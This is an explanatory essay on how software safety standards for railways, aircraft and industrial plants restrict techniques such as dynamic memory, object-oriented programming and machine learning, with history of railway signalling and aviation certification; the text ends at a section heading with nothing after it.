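# What happens when safety standards ban the techniques a new technology depends on

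## How a safety standard can rule out a technique

A safety standard is a published set of requirements and advice for equipment whose failure could injure or kill people. Such standards cover the software in aircraft, railway signalling, medical devices, cars and chemical plants. Much of their text is about how to develop that software, including which programming languages are suitable, how a program should use memory and what records the developer must keep. Over the past four decades, some standards have forbidden, advised against or in effect shut out techniques that newer products depended on, such as allocating memory while a program runs, using processors whose timing is hard to predict, and machine learning. Most of these restrictions are weaker than bans or work differently, though people often call them all bans, and a developer who wants to use a technique needs to know which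 kind of restriction applies.

Engineers once distrusted software in safety systems. Until the 1980s, electromechanical relays carried out the logic that shut down an industrial plant in an emergency. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a Norwegian university text, lists the objections engineers raised when programmable controllers arrived to replace the relays. The workings of software were harder to see, its faults could lie hidden for years until some rare condition triggered them, and it was too easy to change. The profession also had no agreed way of writing software for dangerous uses. The standards later supplied agreed ways of writing it.

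### Who writes the rules and who applies them

The organisations that write standards mostly cannot enforce them. In the late 1990s, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic and programmable safety systems. It generally covers everything except avionics and medical equipment, according to the safety specialist Peter Ladkin's *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems* (2011). Some industries have their own versions. For European railways, the standards body CENELEC publishes EN 50128, which builds on IEC 61508 and takes precedence over it, according to Ladkin's *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety* (2008). Aviation has a separate software standard, DO-178, which RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe publish as equivalent texts. The current version, DO-178C, dates from 2011.

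Certification is an authority's formal finding that a product meets the safety rules that apply to it. Regulators, chiefly the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), certify aircraft. For industrial equipment, private assessment companies do much of this work. IEC 61508 requires an independent assessment, and the 61508 Association, in *FS Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022), recommends assessing each component separately as well as the finished system, because assessing a component requires access to its confidential design.

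A voluntary standard acquires force when an authority accepts it as a means of compliance, a way to show that a product meets a rule. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) calls DO-178C "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of compliance. The circular is not mandatory, but a manufacturer who chooses its method must follow it in all applicable respects. The European counterpart, EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), requires that any alternative ensure an equivalent level of software safety and that EASA approve it for each product. A company with its own method must therefore justify it again for every new product, while a competitor who follows DO-178C uses a method that EASA already accepts.

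Outside aviation, the pressure comes more from the law of negligence and workplace safety. English law requires operators to reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable", and Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) uses IEC 61508 to judge whether they have done so, as Ladkin explains. Operators may use an equivalent standard instead, even an in-house one, but HSE's *Discipline guidance* for assessing hazardous sites notes that an in-house standard may itself derive from IEC 61508 or its process-industry offshoot. According to lecture slides from the University of Bremen, a qualified engineer who deliberately disregards the applicable norms may be liable for the consequences.

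### Integrity levels

How strictly most rules in these standards apply depends on an integrity level, a grade of required rigour set by how bad a failure would be. IEC 61508 and the railway standards use safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4, with SIL 4 the strictest. A railway interlocking, the equipment that stops a signaller from sending two trains onto conflicting routes, typically has to reach SIL 4, because its failure could cause a collision. For equipment in continuous use, SIL 4 means fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours.

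Aviation's levels are lettered the other way, from A for the most critical software to E for the least. The software that moves the control surfaces of a fly-by-wire airliner is level A because a fault in it could bring the aircraft down, while software whose failure has no effect on safety is level E. A technique may therefore raise no objections in one part of an aircraft or plant and serious objections in another.

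### Prohibition, discouragement and the evidence barrier

A developer cannot argue for an exception to an outright prohibition. Such prohibitions seem to be uncommon in the main international standards and more common in manufacturers' manuals and company coding rules. Lundteigen describes one from the automation company ABB. Programmers who write safety functions for its AC 800M controller in Structured Text, a text-based language for industrial equipment, may not use loops, parallel execution or return statements. ABB's engineering software also enforces its configuration rules. Some violations produce a warning that the engineer must acknowledge, and others block the program from reaching the controller. ABB's manual has force because IEC 61508 requires every component sold as compliant to come with a manual containing the information a customer needs to build the component into a safety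 system.

Annexes to the software part of IEC 61508 list techniques and grade each one at each safety integrity level (SIL). A late draft of that part (IEC, 1997) defined four grades: highly recommended (HR), recommended (R), no recommendation either way, and "positively not recommended" (NR). A developer can still use an NR technique, but should set out the reasons during safety planning and agree them with the assessor.

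| Technique or measure | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic reconfiguration | none | NR | NR | NR |
| No dynamic objects | R | HR | HR | HR |
| No dynamic variables | none | R | HR | HR |
| Limited use of recursion | none | R | HR | HR |
| Probabilistic testing | none | R | R | HR |

Dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system rearranges its own software over the remaining hardware after a fault, is a straightforward example of an NR technique. The IEC gave the same grades to artificial intelligence used for fault correction, though Lundteigen overstates them in writing that the standard "does not permit" AI. For dynamic objects and variables, which are pieces of data that receive their memory only while the program runs, the table instead recommends doing without them. A developer who omits an HR measure must also justify the omission and agree it with the assessor,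 so using dynamic memory at SIL 3 takes about as much paperwork as using an NR technique. A note relaxes this requirement if the compiler either guarantees enough memory before the program starts or inserts checks that catch a bad allocation. How hard it is to justify a choice in practice depends a good deal on the assessor.

An evidence barrier rules out a technique without naming it, by requiring proof that the technique cannot supply. AbsInt, a company that sells timing-analysis tools, quotes an example from the car industry's standard, ISO 26262, which requires developers to produce an upper estimate of the resources their software needs, including execution time and storage. This forbids no particular method, but developers cannot give an upper estimate for a program that keeps searching until it finds a good enough answer, with no cap on the number of steps, however well it performs.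 DO-178B, the 1992 aviation software standard, dealt with dynamic memory largely in this way. Such a barrier can be harder to get past than an NR grade, because there is no table entry for which to write a justification. The developer has to invent a new way of producing the evidence, change the technique until it can supply the old kind, or persuade the authority to accept something else.

### Fixed memory, determinism and traceability

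The IEC gave its reasons in a companion volume of descriptions, and they apply even to techniques that usually work. IEC (2000) points out that the address and amount of dynamic memory a program receives depend on the state of the system at that moment, so no compiler or other off-line tool can check them in advance. If too little memory is free at the chosen location, the program may overwrite another variable, such as a pressure limit, without warning. *Static Resource Allocation* (2025), from the consultancy Risknowlogy, adds the danger of fragmentation, in which free memory breaks up into scattered pieces until a request fails. When a program fixes all its memory beforehand, an engineer can read the whole layout from a map before the machine is switched on.

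Determinism means that the same inputs and starting state always give the same output, within a known time where timing matters. Without it, a passed test means less because the same test might fail tomorrow, and a failed test may be impossible to reproduce. Several of the smaller coding rules support determinism. The IEC accepts interrupts, which are signals that make a processor drop one task for another, where they simplify the system. But it requires a maximum computation time for any code where interrupts are not allowed, which lets engineers calculate the longest delay. Recursion, where a routine calls itself, needs a clear criterion that makes its depth predictable.

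Traceability is the ability to follow each written requirement down to the design and code that implement it, and back up again. In Lundteigen's example, the requirement is "The software shall trip the reactor on high pressure." The architecture specification assigns the pressure readings to a safety input module, the shutdown logic to a particular safety controller, and the trip command to the safety network. The detailed design then identifies the pressure transmitter, PT-101, and its exact location (node 3, rack 1, card 2, channel 5), and does the same for the valve. A reviewer can follow this chain down to confirm that the requirement wasn't forgotten, and up to find code that no requirement called for, which tends to be the source of unexpected behavior.

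All of this limits designers to systems that a reviewer can check. Johnson and Butler argued for the same principle at NASA in *Design for Validation*, writing that mathematical verification of flight systems is tractable only if engineers design them for it from the start.

### Why testing cannot take their place

When reliability targets are modest, it is sensible to approve or reject a finished product by running it for long enough and counting its failures, whatever techniques were used to build it. This is harder when the targets are very strict. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite the most familiar of these, fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour for civil airliners, and a figure of 10⁻¹² per hour for a safety-critical processor in urban trains. The airliner figure is less extreme than it looks,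 because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years from just one of the many critical systems on board.

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is no worse than 10⁻⁹, the test must last long enough that a system failing at exactly that rate would have had at most a 5% chance of getting through clean:

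e^(−10⁻⁹ × t) ≤ 0.05, so t ≥ −ln(0.05) / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 × 10⁹ hours.

The test would take about 340,000 years, assuming no failures. The formula is ordinary statistics, and the IEC uses it to set how much service history a reused software module needs. Supporting a failure rate of 10⁻² per demand at 95% confidence takes 300 runs without a failure, and supporting 10⁻⁵ at 99.9% takes 690,000.

Butler and Finelli made a related calculation at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Their example allows a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter per hour than the target above. With one copy on test, the expected wait for the first failure is 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. With ten copies it is 114,000 years, and with 10,000 copies, far more than anyone could afford, it is 114 years.

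They also closed off the obvious ways round. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli took data from an earlier experiment in which a program's chance of failing on any one input fell from 0.98 after the first bug fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. On that trend 23 bugs would have to go before the program met the target, and the last of them alone would take about 340,000 years of running to show itself. (That this matches the earlier figure is a coincidence.)

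Redundancy works well for hardware but is less dependable for software, because programmers make similar mistakes in similar places. Suppose three teams write the same program separately and a voting device takes the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, two versions fail together only about three times in 10¹² executions. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than there would be if failures were independent. It is also impossible to verify independence at the level required, because two versions that fail together once in 10⁷ hours would probably get through a century of testing without doing so.

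The one exception is systems that act rarely. If inputs arrive once a day in service and a tester can run each in a tenth of a second, the waiting time in Butler and Finelli's example drops to 1.3 years. A flight control computer handles ten or more inputs every second, so testing at that rate saves no time.

Littlewood and Strigini treated the probability of failure as a degree of belief. If an observer with no prior opinion has watched a system run for t₀ hours without failure, they should put the probability of another t hours without failure at t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, they should therefore see an even chance of another 1,000. To reach even odds on 10⁹ hours, they must either watch the system run for 10⁹ hours without failure or start with a very strong belief that it is good. That belief has to come from something other than the test, and standards rely on review,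 analysis and disciplined design to provide it.

The same 1993 paper estimates that if a development method has produced a good enough system n times out of n, the chance that it will do so again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes in ten give 11/12, far below the confidence an airliner needs. Aviation's 10⁻⁹ requirement, as Littlewood and Strigini quote it, excludes software faults. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini complained that users of IEC 61508 still could not agree on what following the practices for a given SIL achieves. They acknowledged that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but it is then uncertain whether the test equipment and the program that checks the results can be trusted. They also reported that some practitioners drew the opposite lesson from their work, concluding that if nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹,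 certifying the process was the right approach.

The arithmetic shows that testing is not enough at these levels, but there is little evidence that the favoured design rules are enough either. Standards usually exclude a technique because it obstructs checking, and seldom because anyone has measured a worse accident record.

### Where machine learning fits

A machine learning (ML) component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data. Developers choose a structure, commonly a neural network, with many adjustable parameters. They feed it examples, and an algorithm gradually adjusts the parameters until the outputs are close enough to the right answers. The program that then computes the outputs can be quite short, because the behaviour is in the parameters, of which there may be millions. Arguments about whether such a component could ever be certified often fail to distinguish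 between its determinism, its stability after approval and its traceability.

A frozen model, one whose parameters no longer change once it is in use, can be fully deterministic. Running an ordinary neural network means carrying out a fixed list of multiplications and additions with fixed numbers. The list is the same length for every input, so an engineer can calculate the memory needed in advance and, on suitable hardware, set an upper limit on the running time, which isn't possible for many hand-written programs. Results can still vary between runs because parallel hardware may add numbers in a different order and round them differently, and because some models draw random numbers on purpose, but developers can design out both causes.

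A model that keeps learning in service changes after approval, which is a separate problem from randomness. Such a model may well produce the same outputs every time it is given the same starting parameters and sequence of inputs, but it no longer runs on the parameters the assessor approved. At every SIL, the IEC highly recommends reverifying a changed software module, and at SIL 3 and 4 it also highly recommends revalidating the complete system. The FAA expects an analysis of each modification's effects and of the checks it needs. A model that updated itself every night would call for this work every night. Each update would also restart the count of test hours, because failure-free hours under old parameters are weak evidence about new ones. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same difficulty in ordinary bug fixes, where the harm a bad fix might do has no upper limit.

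Freezing the parameters solves that problem but doesn't make the system traceable. In the reactor example, a reviewer can identify the lines of logic that trip the reactor at high pressure. In a network trained to spot a person on a railway track, nobody can identify the parameters that implement a given clause of the specification, and the specification itself may be little more than a requirement to spot people on tracks. Developers often turn to ML precisely because no one could write the requirement in enough detail to program it. Lundteigen observes that the training data hold the specification of such a system only implicitly, and that reviewers cannot check the code as they would check conventional code. A developer can still document where the data came from, how the training went and how the model scored on its tests, but those records don't explain why the model gives a particular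 output.

For ML, the need for evidence is a more fundamental barrier than any grade in a table. Even if the IEC deleted its entry on artificial intelligence, a developer would still have to show that the software meets its specification, and an ML component has no specification in the usual sense. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, calls it an open question how to verify and validate such components in safety-critical applications.

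## Railway signalling: from relays to computers, 1980s to 2005

In the 1980s, railway engineers had to decide whether to trust computers with safety work that relays had done for decades. A relay is a switch operated by an electric current. In a signalling relay, current through a coil holds up a metal arm, which closes the contacts that light the green lamp. If the current stops for any reason, gravity pulls the arm down, opening the green contacts and closing the red ones. *Fail Safe* (Hadaway, 1967) describes London Transport's precautions with these relays. One contact in each pair was carbon, because a fault current might weld two metal contacts together and hold the green circuit closed. The bearings were large enough to withstand 30 years of heavy vibration.

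Train detection works the same way. On each stretch of line, a current through the rails holds up a relay. A train's wheels and axles short-circuit the current, so the relay drops and the signal turns red. A broken wire has the same effect. Hadaway also sketched a circuit designed only to save power, in which the relay drew current when the signal had to be red. This circuit controlled the signal correctly as long as the wiring was intact, but a broken wire would turn the signal green.

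Engineers call the safer property intrinsic fail-safety. According to the patent application *Microprocessor based safety system*, it depends on the laws of physics and "an exhaustive fault model". The designer lists every way a component can fail and checks that each failure leaves the system in a restrictive state. On a railway, this usually means the train stops.

In practice the list covered the failures that engineers found credible. Hadaway acknowledged that a stray connection between two circuits could energise a relay that should be off, and that the conventional design gave no protection against this. Railways relied instead on screened cables and careful installation. Even so, Hadaway's figures for Britain in 1964 show only five rail passenger deaths in 23 billion passenger miles, about a tenth of the rate for buses and coaches, so any replacement had a high standard to meet.

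### Why a microprocessor does not qualify

A relay can fail in only a few ways, and gravity makes the safe one more likely. A microprocessor has thousands of transistors or more, any of which can stick on or off, and no physical force makes a red signal the more likely result. If a 1 in memory means "track clear", a fault can turn a 0 into a 1 as easily as the reverse. Reich and Bessoir (1993) called such components "not inherently safe" in *Safety of Vital Control and Communication Systems in Guided Ground Transportation*, a report for the US Department of Transportation. They noted that signal engineers distrusted these components partly because nobody could check them by looking. Hadaway had already judged semiconductors generally unsuitable in 1967, because no test for them gave the same assurance as the tests for relays.

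In *Microprocessors in Fail-Safe Systems*, Shook (1986) answered this objection for the American manufacturer General Railway Signal (GRS). Shook conceded that it might be impossible to predict or simulate every failure inside a chip, but argued that designers didn't need to. They could instead list the harmful results and design a check for each. These results were a wrong input, a skipped piece of program, a changed data table, an out-of-date value and a wrong output.

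This is a good argument, but a designer who relies on it cannot promise that a dangerous failure will never happen, because a check on results can miss a corrupted value that happens to look valid. Shook accepted this and pointed out that engineers now had to decide what rate of dangerous failure was acceptable, whereas with relays they had dismissed unlikely faults on intuition and experience.

### Custom, contract and federal regulation

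In Britain, fail-safety was a custom that government inspectors enforced. The Ministry of Transport's published requirements specified many features of signalling but, according to Hadaway, did not mention "fail safe" as such. Inspecting officers nevertheless expected new installations to meet the standard of past practice, or a new standard that satisfied them. Hadaway knew of no generally accepted definition of "fail safe".

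The French position is harder to establish. The patent application refers to intrinsic safety "rules" for components and circuits without attributing them to any law. The Paris transport operator RATP also had considerable power as a customer and later used its contracts to dictate how a supplier wrote software.

In the United States, section 236.5 of the federal signalling regulations required control circuits that affect train safety to follow the closed-circuit principle, under which an interrupted circuit produces the most restrictive condition. The only exception was the trackside equipment of one type of automatic train stop. The regulations dated largely from the 1930s and drew on the railroads' internal rules, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Standards for Development and Use of Processor-Based Signal and Train Control Systems* (2005).

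None of this banned processors. Reich and Bessoir found that the American regulations did not directly address software, and recommended that they require processor-based systems to check themselves continuously. The regulator had already reworded several sections in 1984 to make them less dependent on relays. By 2005, thousands of electronic controllers and similar devices were in use in conventional signal systems.

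The rules' old wording could still make processors expensive to maintain. Railroads had to retest an interlocking's locking functions whenever someone "disarranged" them, and in 1985 the regulator interpreted this to include replacing a relay. Because one circuit board does the work of many relays, replacing it could mean retesting almost the whole interlocking. Reich and Bessoir suggested an exemption for boards that would work only in the installation they were made for. But the regulator had a sensible reason to be strict, because mistakes in wiring and design had been major causes of signals wrongly showing "proceed" for more than five years.

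### Three computers and a vote

British Rail developed Solid State Interlocking (SSI) with two signalling manufacturers. Cribbens (1987), in *Solid-state interlocking (SSI)*, reported that the system was in use at Leamington Spa. Three processors separately perform every safety calculation, and the system acts on a result only if at least two agree. If one processor fails, the other two can continue.

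The third processor is mainly there to keep trains running. If there were only two, a disagreement would show that one was faulty but not which, so the only safe response would be to stop. The third makes it possible to identify the faulty processor by majority vote.

Voting protects well against random hardware faults but not against a mistake in a program that all the processors share. The patent *Computer-based interlocking system* describes three computers that run identical programs and are deliberately unsynchronised. This presumably makes it less likely that one electrical disturbance will corrupt the same step in all three, but a programming error would affect them all. GRS had met this problem in the 1970s. In 1972, a demonstration people mover carried more than 10,000 passengers under a GRS control system that used two computers with the same program and a fail-safe comparator.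 Shook recalled that at a 1977 meeting about a successor, nobody could say how to ensure that the duplicated program was correct. The company soon turned to systems that needed only one processor for safety.

### The coded processor

French engineers also found a way to use one processor. Their coded processor attaches a check code to each safety-related value and carries the code through every calculation. SACEM, a train protection system that entered service on line A of the Paris RER in 1989, used this processor and allowed trains to run every 2 minutes instead of every 2.5.

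A simplified version of such a code shows how this works. Choose a fixed number, the key, here 97. Give every variable its own signature, and number each cycle of the program. Then store each value as

coded value = 97 × value + signature + cycle number.

Suppose that in cycle 7 the program must add x = 12, with signature 5, to y = 30, with signature 11. The coded values are 97 × 12 + 5 + 7 = 1,176 and 97 × 30 + 11 + 7 = 2,928. Their sum is 4,104, which includes the cycle number twice, so the program subtracts 7 and gets 4,097. Dividing by 97 gives 42, the right answer, with a remainder of 23. The remainder must be 5 + 11 + 7 = 23 whatever the values of x and y, so engineers can work it out in advance and a checker can test the calculation without knowing the answer.

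| What happens in cycle 7 | Coded result | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Correct addition | 4,097 | 23 |
| One bit of the result flips, adding 16 | 4,113 | 39 |
| The processor fetches another variable, also equal to 30, with signature 20 | 4,106 | 32 |
| The processor uses the value of y from cycle 6 | 4,096 | 22 |

The code detects the fault in the last two cases even though the answer is still 42. This matters because an out-of-date train position may be right in one cycle and dangerously wrong in the next. With a key of 97, about one random corruption in 97 would leave the correct remainder. A key of around 2⁴⁰ would reduce that to about one in a trillion.

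The method also catches some mistakes that voting between identical programs would miss. If engineers calculate the expected remainders from the source code, a compiler that mistranslates an instruction will produce the wrong remainder. Dollé (2006), in *Vital Software*, wrote that the processor in Siemens's version detects run-time errors from both compiler mistakes and hardware failures and puts the equipment into a safe state.

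GRS arrived at a similar design. Its system, which Rutherford described in *Fail-Safe Microprocessor Interlocking*, represents "true" and "false" for each input by different codewords. To read an input, the processor sends a test word through the input circuit, and the word can come back as the codeword for "true" only if the circuit is live. The permanent memory doesn't contain the "true" codewords, so a faulty program can't copy one from there. Every 50 milliseconds, the processor must deliver a complete new set of check results to a separate device, which uses them to generate a signal that holds up a relay. If the results are wrong or late, gravity drops the relay, which cuts power to the safety outputs.

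### What formal proof added

A coded processor executes a faulty program as written. *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2016) reports that SACEM's developers tested its software extensively, yet unsafe behaviour appeared during trials on the line after validation had finished. A group of experts then tried to prove mathematically, largely by hand, that the program met its safety requirements. According to *Formal methods for Safety Assessment of Critical Software at RATP* (Dmitrieva, 2014), they found ten unsafe bugs that testing had missed.

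Jean-Raymond Abrial, one of those experts, invented the B method, which makes proof part of writing the program. The engineer starts with a statement that must always hold, such as "no section of track contains two trains". An operation that admits a train to a section requires the section to be empty. The engineer must prove that if the statement is true beforehand and this condition is met, the statement is still true afterwards. The engineer then writes a more concrete version, perhaps replacing the set of occupied sections with a table of ones and zeros, and proves that it behaves consistently with the first. The engineer repeats this step until the description is simple enough to translate into code.

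The two techniques therefore cover different errors. As Le Rail (2021) explains, the coded processor ensures that the equipment executes the source code correctly, and B protects the source code against design and coding errors. Neither can correct an initial statement that leaves out a hazard.

RATP paid for the development of software tools for the B method from 1993, and in 1995 it required Matra Transport to use the method for Météor, the driverless line 14. European procurement law later prevented RATP from insisting on B, so its tender documents allowed any method with "an equivalent proving capacity", which the bidder had to demonstrate. This put rival methods in much the same position as an alternative means of compliance in aviation. The railway software standard EN 50128 highly recommended formal methods at SIL 3 and 4 but still allowed suppliers to rely on testing.

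The safety record is encouraging. Bonvoisin reported that no unsafe behaviour had been detected in SACEM after 26 years of operation, and that Météor's software had needed no changes since the line opened in 1998. When RATP applied its own proof method to software that suppliers had already validated, it found unsafe bugs every time. These claims come from an operator that had invested heavily in formal proof, but the bugs it found are hard to dismiss.

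The clean record is weaker evidence than it sounds. If 100 trains each ran 5,000 hours a year for 26 years, they would total 13 million hours. By the formula for failure-free testing, that would show with 95% confidence only that the dangerous failure rate was below about 2 in 10 million hours, a bound more than 20 times the SIL 4 limit. The record also doesn't separate the effect of proof from that of the coded processor or of careful engineering in general.

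### The American rule of 2005

By the 1990s, American railroads wanted to do more than replace relays. Positive train control (PTC) uses computers and communications to prevent collisions and enforce speed limits, but it didn't fit regulations written for trackside circuits. The regulator allowed trials through waivers, and in 1997 it asked an advisory committee of railroads, unions and suppliers to help write a general rule. The regulator first proposed rewriting the old regulations in more neutral language. The railroads found this too restrictive and, with support from suppliers and unions, asked for a broader performance standard.

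The resulting federal rule, 49 CFR Part 236, Subpart H, took effect in June 2005. It requires a railroad to show "to a high degree of confidence" that operation with the new product will be at least as safe as before, but it doesn't require designers to use relays, voting or codes. The evidence goes into a product safety plan, which includes a risk assessment comparing the old and new conditions. The railroad can use numerical or qualitative methods, but must explain why it cannot fairly quantify any risk it assesses qualitatively. Suppliers had argued that software coding errors were one such risk. If a railroad uses different methods for the old and new systems and describes the uncertainty poorly, the regulator is more likely to require an independent assessment.

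For most products, the Federal Railroad Administration expected to accept the railroad's judgement once the railroad had completed the necessary analysis. Where a product needed approval, the agency would examine the evidence and decide for itself. It rejected the purest kind of performance standard, which would have set a maximum number of deaths per million train miles and allowed intervention only when a railroad exceeded that limit, because the agency could then have acted only after people had died.

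"At least as safe as before" was hard to define. One signalling expert objected that existing equipment often performed better than the old rules required, so a comparison with the rules alone could let safety decline. Some committee members feared that comparison with the best available equipment would discourage innovation, and the committee never agreed. Where planned changes in traffic or speed meant adjusting the comparison, the agency chose as its baseline the equipment that was standard practice when it published the rule. The agency also worried that a railroad with an excellent record would face a harder test than one with a poor record, and that developers might adjust their risk estimates to justify a system they had already built.

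The tools for producing the evidence were not ready either. The University of Virginia had been developing a risk model for the rule, but the work proved much harder than expected, and nobody had validated the model by the time the agency wrote the final text. The agency therefore agreed to consider established methods from other industries case by case.

The 2005 rule did not require railroads to install PTC. The advisory committee had estimated in 1999 that a basic system on the largest railroads would cost about $1.2 billion over 20 years and prevent about $500 million in accident costs. Congress made PTC compulsory anyway in the Rail Safety Improvement Act of 2008, and the Federal Railroad Administration then issued another rule with performance standards for the mandated systems.

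## Aircraft software: dynamic memory and object-oriented programming, 1992 to 2011

Airliners already relied on computers in their most critical systems when RTCA and EUROCAE published DO-178B in December 1992, so the industry argued mostly about how to write the software. Two common programming practices, dynamic memory and object-oriented programming, caused much of the difficulty. Object-oriented programming had spread through most of the software industry by the late 1990s, and it usually depends on dynamic memory. DO-178B did not ban dynamic memory, though people often say it did, and many developers behaved as though it had.

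### What DO-178B said

Most of DO-178B consists of objectives, such as showing that the source code follows the design and that the program is compatible with the computer it will run on. In *Object-Oriented Technology (OOT) in Civil Aviation Projects*, the FAA software specialist Leanna Rierson counted 66 objectives for level A software, 28 for level D and none for level E. Developers must also write their own standards for requirements, design and code, and follow them.

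The supposed ban comes from a sentence saying that the design standards should include constraints on the design, "for example, exclusion of recursion, dynamic objects, data aliases, and compacted expressions". (A data alias is a second name for the same piece of memory, and a compacted expression combines several operations into one.) These exclusions are only examples, so a company could allow dynamic objects under stated conditions and still comply. Embedded Software Engineering's *Dynamic Memory Allocation* quotes the sentence as one of the document's "strictures", which is how people usually read it.

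The objection to recursion was also narrower than a ban. DO-178B's design review criteria give the absence of unbounded recursion as an example of what makes a design verifiable. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) lists "unbounded recursive algorithm" among the new or changed glossary entries in DO-178C.

DO-178B's section on planning contains a stronger restriction. As the FAA's *Handbook for Object-Oriented Technology in Aviation (OOTiA)* (2004) quotes it, a project's standards should disallow methods "that produce outputs that cannot be verified" or that conflict with safety requirements. To supply the necessary evidence for dynamic memory, Rierson explained, the developer had to verify both that enough memory would be available and that the program would still run on time.

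A company that copied the examples into its own design standard did end up with a ban, because reviewers check a project against the standards it has adopted. This may be why so many engineers remember a ban.

Some coding standards forbid dynamic memory. The 2004 edition of MISRA C, a set of rules for the C language that began in the British car industry, prohibited it outright. The C++ rules that Lockheed Martin issued in 2005 for the F-35 Joint Strike Fighter let a program allocate dynamic memory while it starts up, but not allocate or release any afterwards. Both standards allow a project to break such a rule if it documents the deviation and gets it approved. Neither binds a civil aircraft developer who hasn't adopted it, because DO-178C does not require any particular coding standard, as Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* points out.

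### How a program runs out of memory

Suppose a program fills a 100 KB heap with ten 10 KB blocks, then releases every other block. Half the heap is free, but in five separate 10 KB gaps. If the program now requests 20 KB, perhaps for a new flight plan, the request fails because a block has to be continuous. An engineer who only added up the sizes would expect the request to succeed, because it would bring the total in use to just 70 KB.

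If the program had released the first five blocks instead, it would have had a single gap of 50 KB and the request would have succeeded. There are 252 ways to release five blocks out of ten, and only six of them leave no two free blocks side by side. A tester who tried one at random would have about a 2% chance of finding the fault. In service, which blocks the program releases might depend on which display pages the pilot has closed.

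The time an allocation takes also varies. Many allocators search through the gaps in the heap until they find one that is large enough, so a request takes longer when the heap is more fragmented. Walls (2010), in *Deterministic dynamic memory allocation & fragmentation in C & C++*, notes that desktop programmers can ignore such difficulties because they have plenty of memory, but embedded programmers cannot. Moving the blocks together removes the fragmentation, but the program has to pause while this happens, and the timing of the pause is hard to predict.

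Programs can also leak memory by failing to return blocks they no longer need. A program that loses 100 bytes a second will use up a megabyte of spare memory in a little under three hours, so it would pass a one-hour test and fail on a long flight.

Wilson, Johnstone and colleagues surveyed decades of research in *Dynamic Storage Allocation* and remarked that people tend to consider memory allocation either solved or insoluble. Both views are understandable, because ordinary allocators work well on typical programs but certification requires a worst-case guarantee.

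Developers usually avoided the problem by allocating all memory at start-up. Rierson suggested creating all objects during initialisation and neither creating nor deleting any afterwards. Because the program never releases memory, no gaps form, and if the memory is too small, the program fails at start-up, when the aircraft is normally on the ground. However, the program must reserve enough memory for its busiest moment. A traffic display that might have to show 200 aircraft holds memory for 200 even when there are none to show.

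Some early C++ projects, mostly in less critical systems, went further and banned the language's "new" and "delete" operations. Their developers still had to test C++'s built-in functions and libraries extensively to understand how these behaved.

### Inheritance and run-time dispatch

An object-oriented program groups data with the routines that act on them. A class is a template for such a group, an object is one instance, and the routines are called methods. A new class can inherit the data and methods of an existing one, add others, and replace (override) inherited methods with its own. This lets programmers reuse a lot of code, which appeals to companies that sell families of similar avionics products for decades.

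Inheritance can also let working code fail without anyone changing it. Elliott's conference presentation *Object-oriented Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification* (2011) gives the example of a class called SpeedController. One method adjusts the speed, and another divides a distance by the speed to calculate the travel time. After a positive adjustment the speed cannot be zero, so the division is safe. A second programmer then writes AutoSpeedController, which inherits from SpeedController but sets its speed through a new method and leaves the old adjustment method empty. When existing code tries to adjust the speed of one of the new objects, the speed stays at zero, and the program divides by it.

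The existing code calls the empty method because of run-time dispatch. When the code calls an object's method for adjusting speed, the program runs the version that belongs to that object's class, and the class may not be determined until the program is running. Compilers usually implement this with a table of methods for each class and a pointer in each object to its class's table.

This complicates structural coverage, DO-178B's measure of how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome on its own. These rules are laborious but clear for conventional programs. Chilenski, Timberlake and Masalskis (2002), in *Issues Concerning the Structural Coverage of Object-Oriented Software*,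 a Boeing study for the FAA, examined how they should apply to object-oriented programs.

Inherited methods were one difficulty. Suppose method 1 calls method 2, and a new class inherits both but overrides method 2. Method 1 is unchanged, but in the new class it calls different code and may use different data. Chilenski and colleagues therefore proposed measuring coverage separately in every class that uses a method, including those that only inherit it. Developers could skip some tests if they analysed the effect of each change and showed that those tests didn't need to be repeated.

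Dispatch also made it unclear how often to test a call that might lead to several methods. Suppose a program calls a method with three versions from 20 places. Executing each call once takes 20 executions, but they might all reach the same version. Testing every version from every place takes 60. As a compromise for levels A to C, Chilenski and colleagues recommended requiring tests to execute every call and every entry in every method table at least once. In this example, 20 well-chosen executions could still be enough. A later FAA report on the same problem called its own recommendation interim, because researchers did not definitively know how to test dispatch adequately.

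The method tables were themselves a problem because the compiler creates them and they never appear in the source code that reviewers read. DO-178B requires developers to trace compiled code back to the source only at level A. Chilenski and colleagues suggested considering such tracing for levels B and C too.

Reuse also had a drawback. Elliott described a general-purpose stack, a simple data store with methods to add an item, remove one, or look at the top one without removing it. If a program never uses the last of these, that method counts as dead code under DO-178B, and the developer has to remove it. A company that wanted to reuse a component might therefore have to cut it down differently for each product.

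### From a list of concerns to a handbook

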